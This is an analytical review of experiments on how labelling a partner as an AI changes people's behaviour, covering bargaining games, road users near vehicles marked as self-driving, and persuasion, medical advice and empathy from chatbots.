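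The classification depends on people reporting their predictions honestly. Someone who defects against a human may claim to have expected defection because that sounds better, but may not make that excuse when the partner is a machine. That would make exploitation of humans look rarer than it is. The trust game avoids this problem because the second player's choice shows exploitation without any prediction, and the gap there was larger.

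### Whether anyone is harmed

In Dvorak and colleagues' games, the penalty remained even though a real person always received the AI's earnings. This suggests that the penalty may be only partly explained by people thinking it harmless to take advantage of a program because it has no use for money.

Godazgar and colleagues tested whether having a human behind the AI makes a difference by varying their instructions. Some groups read that the AI players were independent agents, and others that they made decisions on behalf of human players. The gap between the labels was 16.0 pence a round when the AI was described as independent and 14.8 pence when it acted for a human. This is little evidence of a benefit from having a human behind the AI, though the data do not quite rule out a modest one. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for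 an institution, but people still exploited it in the trust game.

Fu and colleagues found a clearer effect, but only on whether participants accepted the AI's offers. In one condition, the AI's points went to nobody. In another, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI in the same role had earned against someone else, so the AI's points could become another participant's money. Participants accepted 86.0% of the AI's offers below half in the first condition and 97.6% in the second. Their average opening offers to the AI were almost the same, at 38.2 and 38.3 points.

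People may accept more low offers from a program because refusing a greedy program punishes someone who had no part in the offer, whereas refusing a greedy person punishes whoever made it. Another possible reason is that a slightly mean offer takes a few points from the beneficiary, while a refusal puts the whole deal at risk. That risk probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, because a human proposer also loses money when an offer fails, and people accepted only 85.3% of humans' low offers.

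The evidence for this effect is weak. Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings. To avoid hinting at what they hoped to find, they did not say outright that the AI's points could go to another participant. If participants thought their payment depended on the AI they were bargaining with, they would have accepted more offers out of self-interest. Each condition also had only 26 people, and the significance test treats the five or so responses from each person as independent.

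People seem to care less about someone represented by a program than about someone they deal with directly. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study said they were less concerned about equality when ChatGPT decided for the other person than when that person decided directly (2.99 compared with 3.26 on a scale from 0 to 4).

How the AI came to make the decision may matter too. The payoff index was 0.04 lower with ChatGPT than with a human when chance gave ChatGPT the decision, and 0.08 lower when the other person had chosen to delegate it. About half of the increase came from people treating partners better if those partners had kept the decision for themselves, so an AI representative's disadvantage may come partly from better treatment of people who don't delegate.

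### Guilt and the evidence from Japan

People may also exploit an AI that they expect to cooperate because they feel less guilty about it. In the last of their 2021 experiments, Karpus and colleagues used a game in which one player could take a risk purely to help the other. People repaid this help 43% of the time when it came from a human and 22% of the time when it came from an AI. Those who did not repay it reported feeling less guilty if the partner was an AI.

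*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues) later compared the American results with those of 600 people in Japan. As second players in the trust game, 66% of the Japanese participants rewarded a human's trust and 56% an AI's. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated equally often with both. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The Japanese participants felt about as guilty when they had exploited a human.

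This fits the idea that guilt restrains people, but doesn't show that it does. The researchers asked about feelings only after the game, and compared only people who had exploited their partner. In the American trust game, about two-thirds of second players exploited an AI and a quarter exploited a human. Those who exploited a human may have been unusually selfish, so any difference in guilt between the two groups may partly reflect their character rather than whether their partner was an AI.

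The Japanese result also does not rule out a penalty in Japan. Across both games, among people who knew or expected that the partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. Karpus and colleagues calculate that their experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. There is stronger evidence that the penalty in the trust game is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it is uncertain whether the same is true in the prisoner's dilemma.

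Fu and colleagues' results add to the doubt, because their participants in Osaka clearly offered less to an AI. The two Japanese experiments used different games and different kinds of participants, and the first was run in 2021, before ChatGPT. So a result from one country may not hold for another game there, or for the same game five years later.

### When people cannot tell who did what

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) gave three people and a programmed player 100 tokens each per round, and each player decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by half and all four players shared it equally, so each token returned only 0.375 to the person who contributed it but 1.5 to the group. Players saw the group's total but, unlike the two sides in a negotiation, could not see what each of the others did.

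In a study of 236 participants by Mutzner and colleagues, people contributed an average of 0.4 tokens less when the programmed player was labelled as an AI. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more, and the researchers treated differences of up to five tokens in either direction as too small to matter. Nearly a fifth of participants doubted that the group was as described, but the effect was still not significant when they were excluded.

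Mutzner and colleagues suggest that people respond to the group's behaviour when they cannot trace individual contributions. In support of this, the programmed fourth player gave everything in some groups and nothing in others, and this also made no detectable difference to what people contributed. But this result limits what the experiment can show about labels, because if people hardly reacted to the player's generosity, they had little reason to react to its label. The finding about labels may apply to large anonymous groups, but it gives no reason to expect the penalty to disappear in a negotiation.

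### What people learn from a label

A label also lets people link a partner's behaviour to whether it is a human or an AI. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues had people choose partners in groups of ten humans and five bots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round, a selector asked two candidates a question each, then either kept ten points or invested them in one of the candidates. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to send back. Bots returned about 19 points on average and humans about 12.

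When labels identified the bots, selectors avoided them at first, but the share of investments going to humans fell from 59% in the first two rounds to 42% in the last five. Without labels, selectors showed no preference, even though the bots were better partners and wrote noticeably longer messages. In the first experiment, participants did not know that bots were present, and selectors came to expect too much from human candidates, apparently because they attributed the bots' generosity to people in general.

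The reversal is somewhat uncertain, since each condition had only 15 groups and the early and late preferences both only just reached statistical significance. Still, people's stated expectations changed too. By the final round, selectors who saw labels expected about 18 points from a bot and 13 from a human, close to the actual amounts.

In Godazgar and colleagues' game, by contrast, the gap did not narrow over ten rounds. A likely reason is that the players labelled AI were ordinary people who bargained like everyone else, so the others had no better behaviour to discover. Jiang and colleagues' selectors also earned more by choosing a bot, which gave them a selfish reason to change their minds. Their experiment shows that experience can correct a low expectation of an AI, but it does not test whether people become less willing to exploit one. Learning that an AI is reliably generous could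 make exploiting it more tempting.

### What a negotiation trial needs to report

Two trials of the same negotiating program could reach opposite conclusions because of choices that might go unreported, such as the number of rounds. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, bots lost business over the first two rounds when they were disclosed as bots, but gained some in later rounds, so a two-round trial would have found only the loss. Reports are therefore more useful if they give results for each round rather than a single average, and state whether participants kept the same partner or met a new one each time. They also need to give the share of negotiations that ended in a deal separately from the terms of those deals, since the label can affect one more than the other.

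The exact label also matters, including any name or character attached to it. Bazazi and colleagues labelled partners as female or male, and people cooperated with 58.6% of the female partners and 39.7% of the male ones. That gap is several times larger than the one between humans and AI, so researchers who compare a program called Emma with a human called James could easily mistake an effect of gender for an effect of AI. Readers also need to know whether participants saw human and AI partners side by side, and how many doubted what they were told. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, 9.2% said they had doubted that the AI players were AI.

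The country and the date belong in the report because the American and Japanese results differ and the technology has changed since researchers collected some of them. The report should also quote what participants were told about who receives the AI's earnings, because people can respond only to a beneficiary they know about. In most of these experiments, the AI's earnings went to nobody or to another participant, whereas a commercial program usually bargains for a company. Fu and colleagues mention Walmart, which has used chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with its suppliers. A supplier may feel less sympathy for a large retailer than a participant feels for another participant, but may also want to keep the retailer's business. Of the experiments described here, only Karpus and colleagues' follow-ups come close to this case, and their participants learned little more than that the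 AI earned money for an institution.

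## Road users around vehicles marked as self-driving

Other road users can take advantage of a self-driving car that reliably gives way, much as a bargainer can with a cooperative program. In bargaining experiments, many people were ready to exploit such a program, but a driver who misjudges a car risks a collision rather than a few points in a game. Trials in traffic therefore need separate evidence on whether people behave differently near a vehicle because they think it drives itself.

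The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Jenness and colleagues ran for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They published it in June 2026 but collected the data in 2019 on Maryland freeways, where nobody was testing self-driving cars at the time.

### A marked car on the freeway

The research vehicle was a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a system that steers and controls speed on some highways while the driver watches the road. The researchers tested it with three appearances, one of which was that of an ordinary Cadillac. For the other two, they covered it with signs reading "self-driving" and "automated vehicle" and put a pod on the roof with an illuminated sign. The illuminated sign read "Automation ON" in one and "Automation OFF" in the other.

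They combined each appearance with two driving styles. In the manual style, the driver kept both hands visible on the wheel, followed the traffic at up to 5 mph over the limit and varied the speed slightly. In the assisted style, Super Cruise held the lane and kept to the speed limit while the driver's hands stayed out of sight. This gave six conditions, with eight trips in each. The same person drove every trip, wearing sunglasses and avoiding eye contact. A second researcher sat in the back behind tinted glass and noted how passing drivers reacted, while sensors measured the vehicles ahead and behind.

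The table combines the two driving styles. Its percentages come from the counts that Jenness and colleagues give for each condition.

| Behaviour of other drivers | No sign | Automation OFF | Automation ON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for over two seconds while passing | 2.9% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Looked surprised while passing | 0.1% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
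| Average time taken to pass | about 4.5 s | about 5.8 s | about 5.8 s |
| Tailgated (share of vehicles following) | 11.1% | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Cut in closely (share of vehicles entering the lane ahead) | 11.8% | 12.7% | 14.3% |

The markings drew attention. Twenty drivers waved or gestured and people in 28 vehicles appeared to take photos or videos, all while passing the marked car. Drivers also took over a second longer to pass it and were about twice as likely to move a lane further away. Jenness and colleagues note that other research has linked looking away from the road for more than two seconds to a higher crash risk, so the markings may have created a small hazard.

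Drivers showed no clear sign of exploiting the marked car. The researchers counted a vehicle as tailgating if it stayed less than a second behind for at least 20 seconds, and as cutting in if it entered the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead. Neither behaviour differed significantly between the marked and unmarked car.

The experiment could have missed a substantial rise in cut-ins. The rate was 13.5% of 869 lane entries with the markings and 11.8% of 431 without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of about two percentage points to a rise of about five, so the data are compatible with a relative increase of more than 40%. The experiment would have needed about 2,000 lane entries with the markings and as many without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 15%.

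### What the ON and OFF signs separate

A car covered in large lettering with a box on its roof might attract stares whatever the lettering said. But the car looked almost the same with the ON sign as with the OFF sign, so if drivers behaved differently, they were presumably responding to what the sign meant. Of the eight behaviours the researchers compared between the two signs, only surprise and tailgating differed significantly.

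More passing drivers looked surprised at the ON sign than at the OFF sign, which fits the idea that they understood it. The difference was largest when the hands of the marked vehicle's driver were out of sight, with 8.1% looking surprised at the ON sign and 3.7% at the OFF sign. With the hands visible, the figures were 5.4% and 4.2%. But the observer knew which sign was lit and judged each face as it went past, so expectations may have influenced the count. Jenness and colleagues had planned to have people code videos without knowing which sign was lit, but their cameras couldn't show the passing drivers clearly enough.

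The tailgating result doesn't have this problem, because radar measured the distances. Jenness and colleagues describe it as drivers being less likely to tailgate when the sign read ON. But the rate with the ON sign was close to the rate with no sign, while the rate with the OFF sign was higher. There is no obvious reason why a car marked as under human control would attract more tailgating than an ordinary one. With eight comparisons, one difference of this strength (p = 0.022) could easily be due to chance.

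The car still had "self-driving" written on it when the roof sign read OFF, so even a reliable difference between the signs would show only that people care whether the automation is switched on. The tenfold jump in long glances could come from the "self-driving" label or simply from the car's odd appearance. Jenness and colleagues suggest a further test with unusual markings unrelated to automation.

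A person also sat in the driver's seat on every trip. Other drivers may have assumed that this person would step in if necessary, and might treat an empty car differently.

### Hiding the driver

In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues tested reactions to an apparently empty car, although Californian law still required a person in the driver's seat of any self-driving car under test. They ran a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden human plays the part of an AI.

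The team first built a costume in the shape of a car seat from wire mesh and papier-mâché, with an ordinary seat cover on top. The driver wore it, looked out through thin black fabric and steered from the bottom of the wheel in black gloves. The team then fitted a Volkswagen with a roof-mounted laser scanner, radars and cameras as props, and added stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". The driver practised the route without the costume, and then in costume with no pedestrians around.

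During the trial, the car waited out of the way until a coordinator saw someone walking towards a crossing on the Stanford campus. The coordinator radioed the person's direction, speed and distance, and the driver tried to arrive just as the person was about to cross. Cameras filmed the encounter. Interviewers then stopped people who were willing to talk and asked them to describe what had happened. To avoid suggesting the answer, they waited until the end of that part of the interview to ask directly whether people could tell that there was no driver.

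The team filmed 67 people, including 18 at a traffic circle used mostly by cyclists. Of the 30 they interviewed, 24 said they had seen no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Most people crossed in front of it normally. Only two clearly walked around it, both on the second day, when the driver approached faster and sometimes started moving again after stopping. Those two seem to have been reacting to the car's erratic movement, since the empty seat and the stickers were the same on both days.

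Rothenbücher and colleagues did not also test encounters with a visible driver, so their study cannot show how much the empty seat changed people's behaviour. It shows that the disguise works and that most people manage to cross without seeing a driver. The setting may have helped, since Stanford students are probably more used to experimental technology than most pedestrians.

Some people take advantage of cars marked as self-driving. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) describes ten cases in which pedestrians deliberately obstructed or harassed a car with a hidden driver. The cases came from five studies in three countries over four years. The behaviour ranged from playful to aggressive, and the paper calls it griefing, a term from online games for deliberately spoiling other people's play.

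Ten cases show that obstruction happens, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of encounters in all five studies and a comparison with an ordinary car on the same streets, because pedestrians sometimes block human drivers too. Even a low rate could matter to a company with thousands of cars, since one person standing in the road can hold up a car that will not drive round them.

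### People who do not notice

In a road trial, a label can only affect people who see it. Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, had 37 people in the Dutch city of Delft cycle past a slow-moving Toyota four times. The car had no self-driving markings, and on two of the passes a seat costume hid the driver. When the researchers asked afterwards what had stood out, only 11 cyclists (30%) mentioned the missing driver.

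Most of the cyclists who did not mention the missing driver were not looking for one. When asked in a second session to call out whether there was a driver, the cyclists were right 93% of the time. They looked at the car for 45% of the ten seconds before passing it, compared with 27% in the first session. In the first session, somewhat more cyclists may have noticed the empty seat than the 30% who mentioned it, but most seem to have dealt with the car by watching how it moved.

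People are more likely to notice that the driver is missing when the car has conspicuous props. Berge and colleagues report that people noticed in about 80 to 90% of encounters in earlier hidden-driver studies, most of which tried to make the car look convincingly self-driving. But some of those people may have been unable to see into the car. In one of the studies, 79% of participants correctly reported that there was no driver, but only 52% recognised a driver who was present, probably because of glare on the windscreen. If researchers ask only about an empty seat, they will count people who couldn't see inside as having noticed that the driver was missing.

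Marking a vehicle therefore doesn't make everyone around it aware that it is self-driving. In Maryland, about 70% of drivers passing the marked Cadillac did not give it a long glance, though some of them may have read the sign quickly. The average effect understates the effect on those who noticed, as it does when only some participants believe a label, and so could understate the effect in a city where everyone recognises the cars.

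### The label and the motion

Unlike the recordings of Waymo's cars in real traffic, a driving simulator lets researchers keep a car's motion identical and change only its label. Li, Lee and colleagues did this with 40 drivers at the University of Leeds in *Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?* Each participant met an oncoming car where parked vehicles left room for only one car to pass. A message beforehand told them whether the other car was automated or manually driven.

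To make the manual label believable, the researchers told participants that an experimenter was driving the other car from a second simulator. The experimenter sat behind a curtain and pressed the pedals to make the right noises, while software controlled the car in every trial. Participants rated how safe they felt, how well they understood the car and how much they trusted it. The label made no significant difference to any of these ratings. When the other car gave way, the ratings were higher if it also moved sideways as it slowed, which made its intention clearer.

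Li and colleagues reported only the questionnaire results, so we can't tell whether people drove differently. Someone could rate both cars as equally safe and still be more willing to go first when meeting the automated one. The participants also gave their ratings after seeing how the car behaved, and they probably learned more from that than from the message.

An earlier simulator trial did measure driving. In *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), the British transport research company TRL asked 60 drivers to cross a line of 20 cars at a junction. The cars all moved at 20 mph, and the gaps grew from half a second to six and a half seconds. Some cars had a roof sensor that marked them as automated, and an information sheet had told participants how such cars behave.

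Drivers did not accept smaller gaps in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones, but they did accept smaller gaps when 80% of the traffic was automated than when 20% was. Perhaps they formed an impression of the traffic as a whole instead of checking the roof of each car, in which case comparing individual vehicles would miss part of the label's effect. Most participants said afterwards that they had judged the size of the gap and whether it was safe. TRL warns that patient, cautious drivers may have been over-represented, and they are the least likely to exploit another car.

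An average can also hide differences between people. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) reviews a Dutch hidden-driver experiment that suggested drivers might exploit a self-driving car by merging abruptly in front of it. It also describes a study that cast doubt on this general conclusion and found that only people who believed in the technology followed a self-driving car more closely. If sceptics keep further away while believers move closer, a label could change many people's driving and leave the average almost the same.

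Rahmani and colleagues' own analysis approaches the problem from the other side, by comparing two fleets that were both recognisable but drove differently. They used recordings from Waymo's cars and from test cars run by the ride-hailing company Lyft, at junctions where every driver faces a stop sign. For each encounter, they calculated a time advantage for the vehicle that eventually went first:

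time advantage = (other vehicle's distance ÷ its speed) − (first vehicle's distance ÷ its speed)

Both distances are to the point where the paths meet. A negative value means that the vehicle that went first had been on course to arrive second. When a human driver went ahead of a self-driving car, the value was negative more often with Lyft's cars than with Waymo's. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that people took advantage of Lyft's cars more, probably because Lyft's cars drove more cautiously.

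This is weaker evidence than it seems that motion matters more than appearance, because a negative value also arises when the self-driving car is on course to arrive first and slows down without anyone forcing it to. A more direct measure is how hard the second vehicle had to brake to avoid a collision. When Lyft's cars crossed paths with a human driver, the maximum braking they needed averaged 0.65 metres per second squared, compared with 0.61 for human drivers who gave way to other humans in the same recordings. Lyft's cars needed slightly less braking than human drivers when the vehicles were merging, and Waymo's cars needed less than human drivers in both situations. Lyft's cars may therefore have fared worse than Waymo's, but these figures do not show that people treated them worse than they treat each other.

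### Drivers in cities with robotaxis

The drivers in Jenness and colleagues' study had probably never met a self-driving car before. People in cities with driverless taxis may meet several a day and have time to learn what they can get away with. This would fit Alhuraish and colleagues' finding that, overall, 68% of drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo left less than ten metres, compared with 52% of those who cut in ahead of another vehicle.

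But Alhuraish and colleagues measured how closely people cut in, which doesn't show how often they do it. Their counts of cut-ins don't show whether drivers did it more often to the Waymo, because each recording contained one Waymo and could include many other vehicles. To compare the rates, they would need to know how many opportunities drivers had to cut in ahead of the Waymo and ahead of the other vehicles. They acknowledge that the Waymo may also have created some of those opportunities by leaving more space in front.

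The recordings are also old. The analysis appeared in 2026 but used a dataset that a conference paper had described in 2021, so it provides little evidence of how people treat robotaxis now. To find out whether exploitation is growing, researchers would need to measure it on the same streets repeatedly as residents get used to the cars. They would also need to track software updates, because a more assertive car could reduce exploitation even if people had become more willing to try it.

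More recent accounts are anecdotal. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), some passengers described other vehicles cutting off cautious robotaxis, and one remarked that drivers in Wuhan won't necessarily yield, which may be as much about Wuhan traffic as about robotaxis. The Austin driver who goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs deliberately exploits them, but other people quoted in the same InsideEVs article thought that Waymos had become more aggressive, or said that the cars ran stop signs themselves. These accounts show that some people notice and use the cars' caution, but not how common this is.

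### Whether to mark test vehicles

Most people want to know when a car is driving itself. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 4,860 people in the United Kingdom in late 2021, and 86% agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself. In a parallel American survey of 1,890 people, 78% agreed. The motoring organisation AAA found that 62% of American drivers would feel safer if self-driving vehicles had clear markings, according to AutoInc.'s *Drivers should know if they are sharing the road*.

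Experts are less convinced. In a companion survey, Tennant and colleagues (2022) found that only 46% of them agreed. The sample was just 80 people, many of whom the researchers already knew, but about three-quarters had some role in developing self-driving cars. The gap between the experts and the public is large enough that it probably reflects a real disagreement.

The main argument for marking self-driving cars is that it tells people what to expect. These cars tend to stop fully at stop signs and keep to speed limits where many human drivers don't. Jenness and colleagues cite early indications that other vehicles may be more likely to rear-end them. A driver who knows that the car ahead is automated might leave more room. Marking also lets people who never agreed to take part in a test keep away from it, as some drivers did in Maryland.

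One argument against marking self-driving cars is that it invites other road users to take advantage of them. Tennant and colleagues suggest that experts worry more than the public does about pedestrians exploiting cautious cars. Members of the British public also expected people, especially other drivers, to exploit self-driving cars, but still wanted to be able to identify them. So far, none of the experiments that changed only the label has found a clear increase in risky driving around an individual car that people thought was automated. However, these experiments mostly involved people with no experience of self-driving cars, and ten cases of deliberate obstruction are a reason to take the concern seriously.

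Marking can also distort a developer's data. In Maryland, it changed how long other drivers stayed alongside and how many moved away, so a marked test car would have met slightly different traffic from an unmarked one. This matters if the developer wants to know how the software handles traffic that treats the car like any other. Leaving off the lettering would not fully solve the problem, because the sensors on many self-driving cars also identify them. A developer can't easily remove every sign of automation unless the software runs in the background while a person drives.

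Where the law doesn't decide whether self-driving cars are marked, developers could settle part of the argument with an experiment. Each day they could put removable markings on a random selection of otherwise identical cars, run the same software on all of them and compare how often other drivers cut in. Jenness and colleagues could not switch their car's appearance at random between trips, because applying the markings took professional work, and their 48 trips produced only 1,300 lane entries. A large fleet could collect several times as many, and developers could repeat the comparison every few months to see whether the effect changes as people get to know the cars.

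## Chatbots that persuade, advise and befriend

Trials of chatbots often measure what people think and feel after a conversation, such as whether they changed their minds, whether they would follow the chatbot's advice, or how close they felt to it. An AI label seems to affect some of these outcomes more than others, possibly because it matters little when the outcome depends on the content, as when a good argument persuades, and more when people value another person's attention. The evidence supports part of this explanation, but a label can also matter when the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

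### Telling people what a chatbot is for

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure in an online experiment with 1,500 UK adults. Participants rated one of 60 policies, discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. It had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to the disclosure.

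Support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent notice, before and during the chat, that they were talking to an AI. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw a similar notice with a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. Participants in this group could also read those instructions.

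The AI notice alone therefore made almost no difference. In the main model, the gap was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about two points less persuasion to two points more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat any gap smaller than 3.7 points as negligible.

However, the notice gave people little new information. In every group, including the one without a notice, 98 or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the group without a notice remembered seeing one. So the experiment cannot show how persuasive the chatbot would be to people who took it for a human. The warmth ratings also suggest that people already knew they were talking to an AI. If the notice had failed only because arguments persuade people regardless of who makes them, people might still have felt colder towards a chatbot with an AI notice, but they did not.

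People did learn something new from the warning about the chatbot's purpose. Those who saw it argued back more in their heads, found the chatbot more manipulative, rated it five points colder and judged the campaign behind it more harshly. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0), so they hadn't lost interest.

The warning revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which of these mattered most. People may have reacted mainly to the concealment. The warning may also have made some people reluctant to admit that the chatbot had changed their minds. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar effect from telling people that a chatbot is politically biased. Those who received the stronger version of this message rated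 the chatbot's persuasiveness 0.31 standard deviations lower.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories

To test whether people resist an argument because it comes from an AI, researchers need a group that believes it comes from a human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that experts reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was an "expert".

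Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in other beliefs fell by about 5, with no significant difference between the labels. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly data favour one model over another, of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. That figure comes from dropping six terms from the model at once, including the chatbot's tone and several interactions, so it does not measure the evidence about the label alone.

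The "expert" label also convinced only some people. In written comments at the end, 45% of that group clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Judging by the precision of the paper's other estimates, the experiment probably rules out an average label effect of more than about four points. If the label changed the beliefs of only half the participants, the effect among that half could still be as large as about eight points. Boissin and colleagues found no difference when they excluded people who had detected the AI, though such exclusions can make the groups less comparable.

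*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a clear label effect with a similar method. People with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. The researchers told the human-label group that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and added artificial delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this more believable.

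Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when the chatbot was labeled an AI and 13 points when it was labeled a human. In a control group that discussed an unrelated topic with the AI, it rose by less than a point. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to make the chatbot more persuasive, because people might feel less judged by a machine. People rated the chatbot as more neutral when it was labeled a human, and this appeared to account for much of the difference in persuasion. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so those whom the chatbot had persuaded may have rated it more favorably.

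The human-label result also leaves out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which is about a third of those who finished that condition. The comparison may therefore favour the human label, if the people who believed it were also easier to persuade. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the excluded people's confidence fell by 7.1 points, the same as under the AI label:

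average drop under the human label = (182 × 12.9 + 87 × 7.1) ÷ 269 ≈ 11.0 points

The advantage of the human label would then be about four points instead of six. If the excluded people had not changed their minds at all, the advantage would be under two points. The two experiments therefore differ less than they first appear to. An average effect of two to four points in Ballot and colleagues' experiment would be compatible with Boissin and colleagues' results.

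The topic could explain the remaining difference, since people may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people had become more wary of chatbots by the time of their study. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin says her result does not mean the source never matters.

### The same medical advice under different labels

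Readers often cannot judge medical advice for themselves. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two experiments in which 2,280 people saw the same answers to patients' questions about topics such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. The researchers attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI, or an AI working with a doctor. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them.

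In the first experiment, people rated the advice as 0.28 standard deviations less reliable and 0.27 less empathic when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Adding a doctor to the AI label did not improve these ratings. The AI label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so it did not lower their opinion of everything about the text.

In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice when told that an AI had been involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. But when Reis and colleagues offered a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, 18.5% saved it under the AI label and 19.3% under the doctor label. Saving a link may show only curiosity, so this does not prove that people would follow the advice equally often, but stated intentions may exaggerate the label's effect on behaviour. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages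 for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, which found a similar pattern. AI communicators changed people's attitudes and behaviour as much as human ones did, but changed their stated intentions less.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) surveyed 1,502 American adults in July 2025 and found that the stated source of health advice still affected its credibility. On a five-point scale, people rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 when it was attributed to a human nurse, 3.21 when it was attributed to ChatGPT, and 3.13 when it was attributed to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, so presenting the AI as a specialist brought no benefit.

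Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice matched common sense. For instance, some people read that a patient with chest discomfort should seek emergency care, and others read that the patient probably had acid reflux. The researchers conclude that the message matters more than the source, but this depends on what people were asked to rate. Advice that matched common sense scored 0.34 points higher for credibility, and advice from the human nurse scored higher by about the same amount. When people rated on a four-point scale whether the patient should follow the advice, matching common sense raised the rating by 0.28 points, while coming from the human nurse raised it by only about 0.15.

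The size of a label effect can also depend on who takes part. People who were more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, although the correlation was weak (0.18). A trial that recruits many of these sceptics may find a smaller penalty for AI advice than one that recruits regular patients.

Learning that a doctor uses AI can make people less willing to see that doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when the description of the doctor did not mention AI. It averaged 3.32 when the description said the doctor used AI only for administration, and about 3.15 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis or treatment.

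Blinded studies provide weaker evidence about the effect of labels, because people's guesses depend on what they read. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians were about as accurate as chance when guessing whether psychological advice came from an expert or an AI, but they gave higher ratings to advice they thought an expert had written. They may have favoured experts, or assumed that the better advice came from experts. Only an experiment that assigns the labels can separate these explanations.

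### Closeness and empathy

People who tell a chatbot about a painful experience may want to feel that someone cares, as well as to get a helpful answer. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations and read replies written by an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the participant and sharing their feelings. Among participants who saw the human label, those who suspected that an AI had helped with the reply rated it lower.

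In the first of these studies, the label changed empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found an effect of 0.47 among 272 people. The label clearly affected whether people thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but it had no significant effect on whether they felt understood.

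Kleinert and colleagues found that closeness also depends on what the conversation is about. Their two double-blind studies included 492 people, and in one of them every participant believed their partner was human. Participants felt closer to the AI than to real students only when the questions were emotional, such as one about a most treasured memory. With small talk, the human answers scored higher (4.33 compared with 3.82 on the nine-point scale), but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's emotional answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words.

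Although the AI label removed that advantage, people still grew closer to a partner labelled as an AI. Their closeness rose by 1.03 points over the conversation, compared with 1.21 points when the label said human. The final gap between the labels was 0.45 points, so about 0.27 points of it must have existed after a few introductory questions. The AI label seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it slowed later growth. A trial that reported only the gain would therefore show a smaller label effect than one that reported the final score.

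The experiment may also overstate the effect of an honest AI label in ordinary use. The AI partner shared an invented student's treasured memories, which may seem strange or false to someone who knows it is an AI. A chatbot that never claimed a human life would not create that contradiction.

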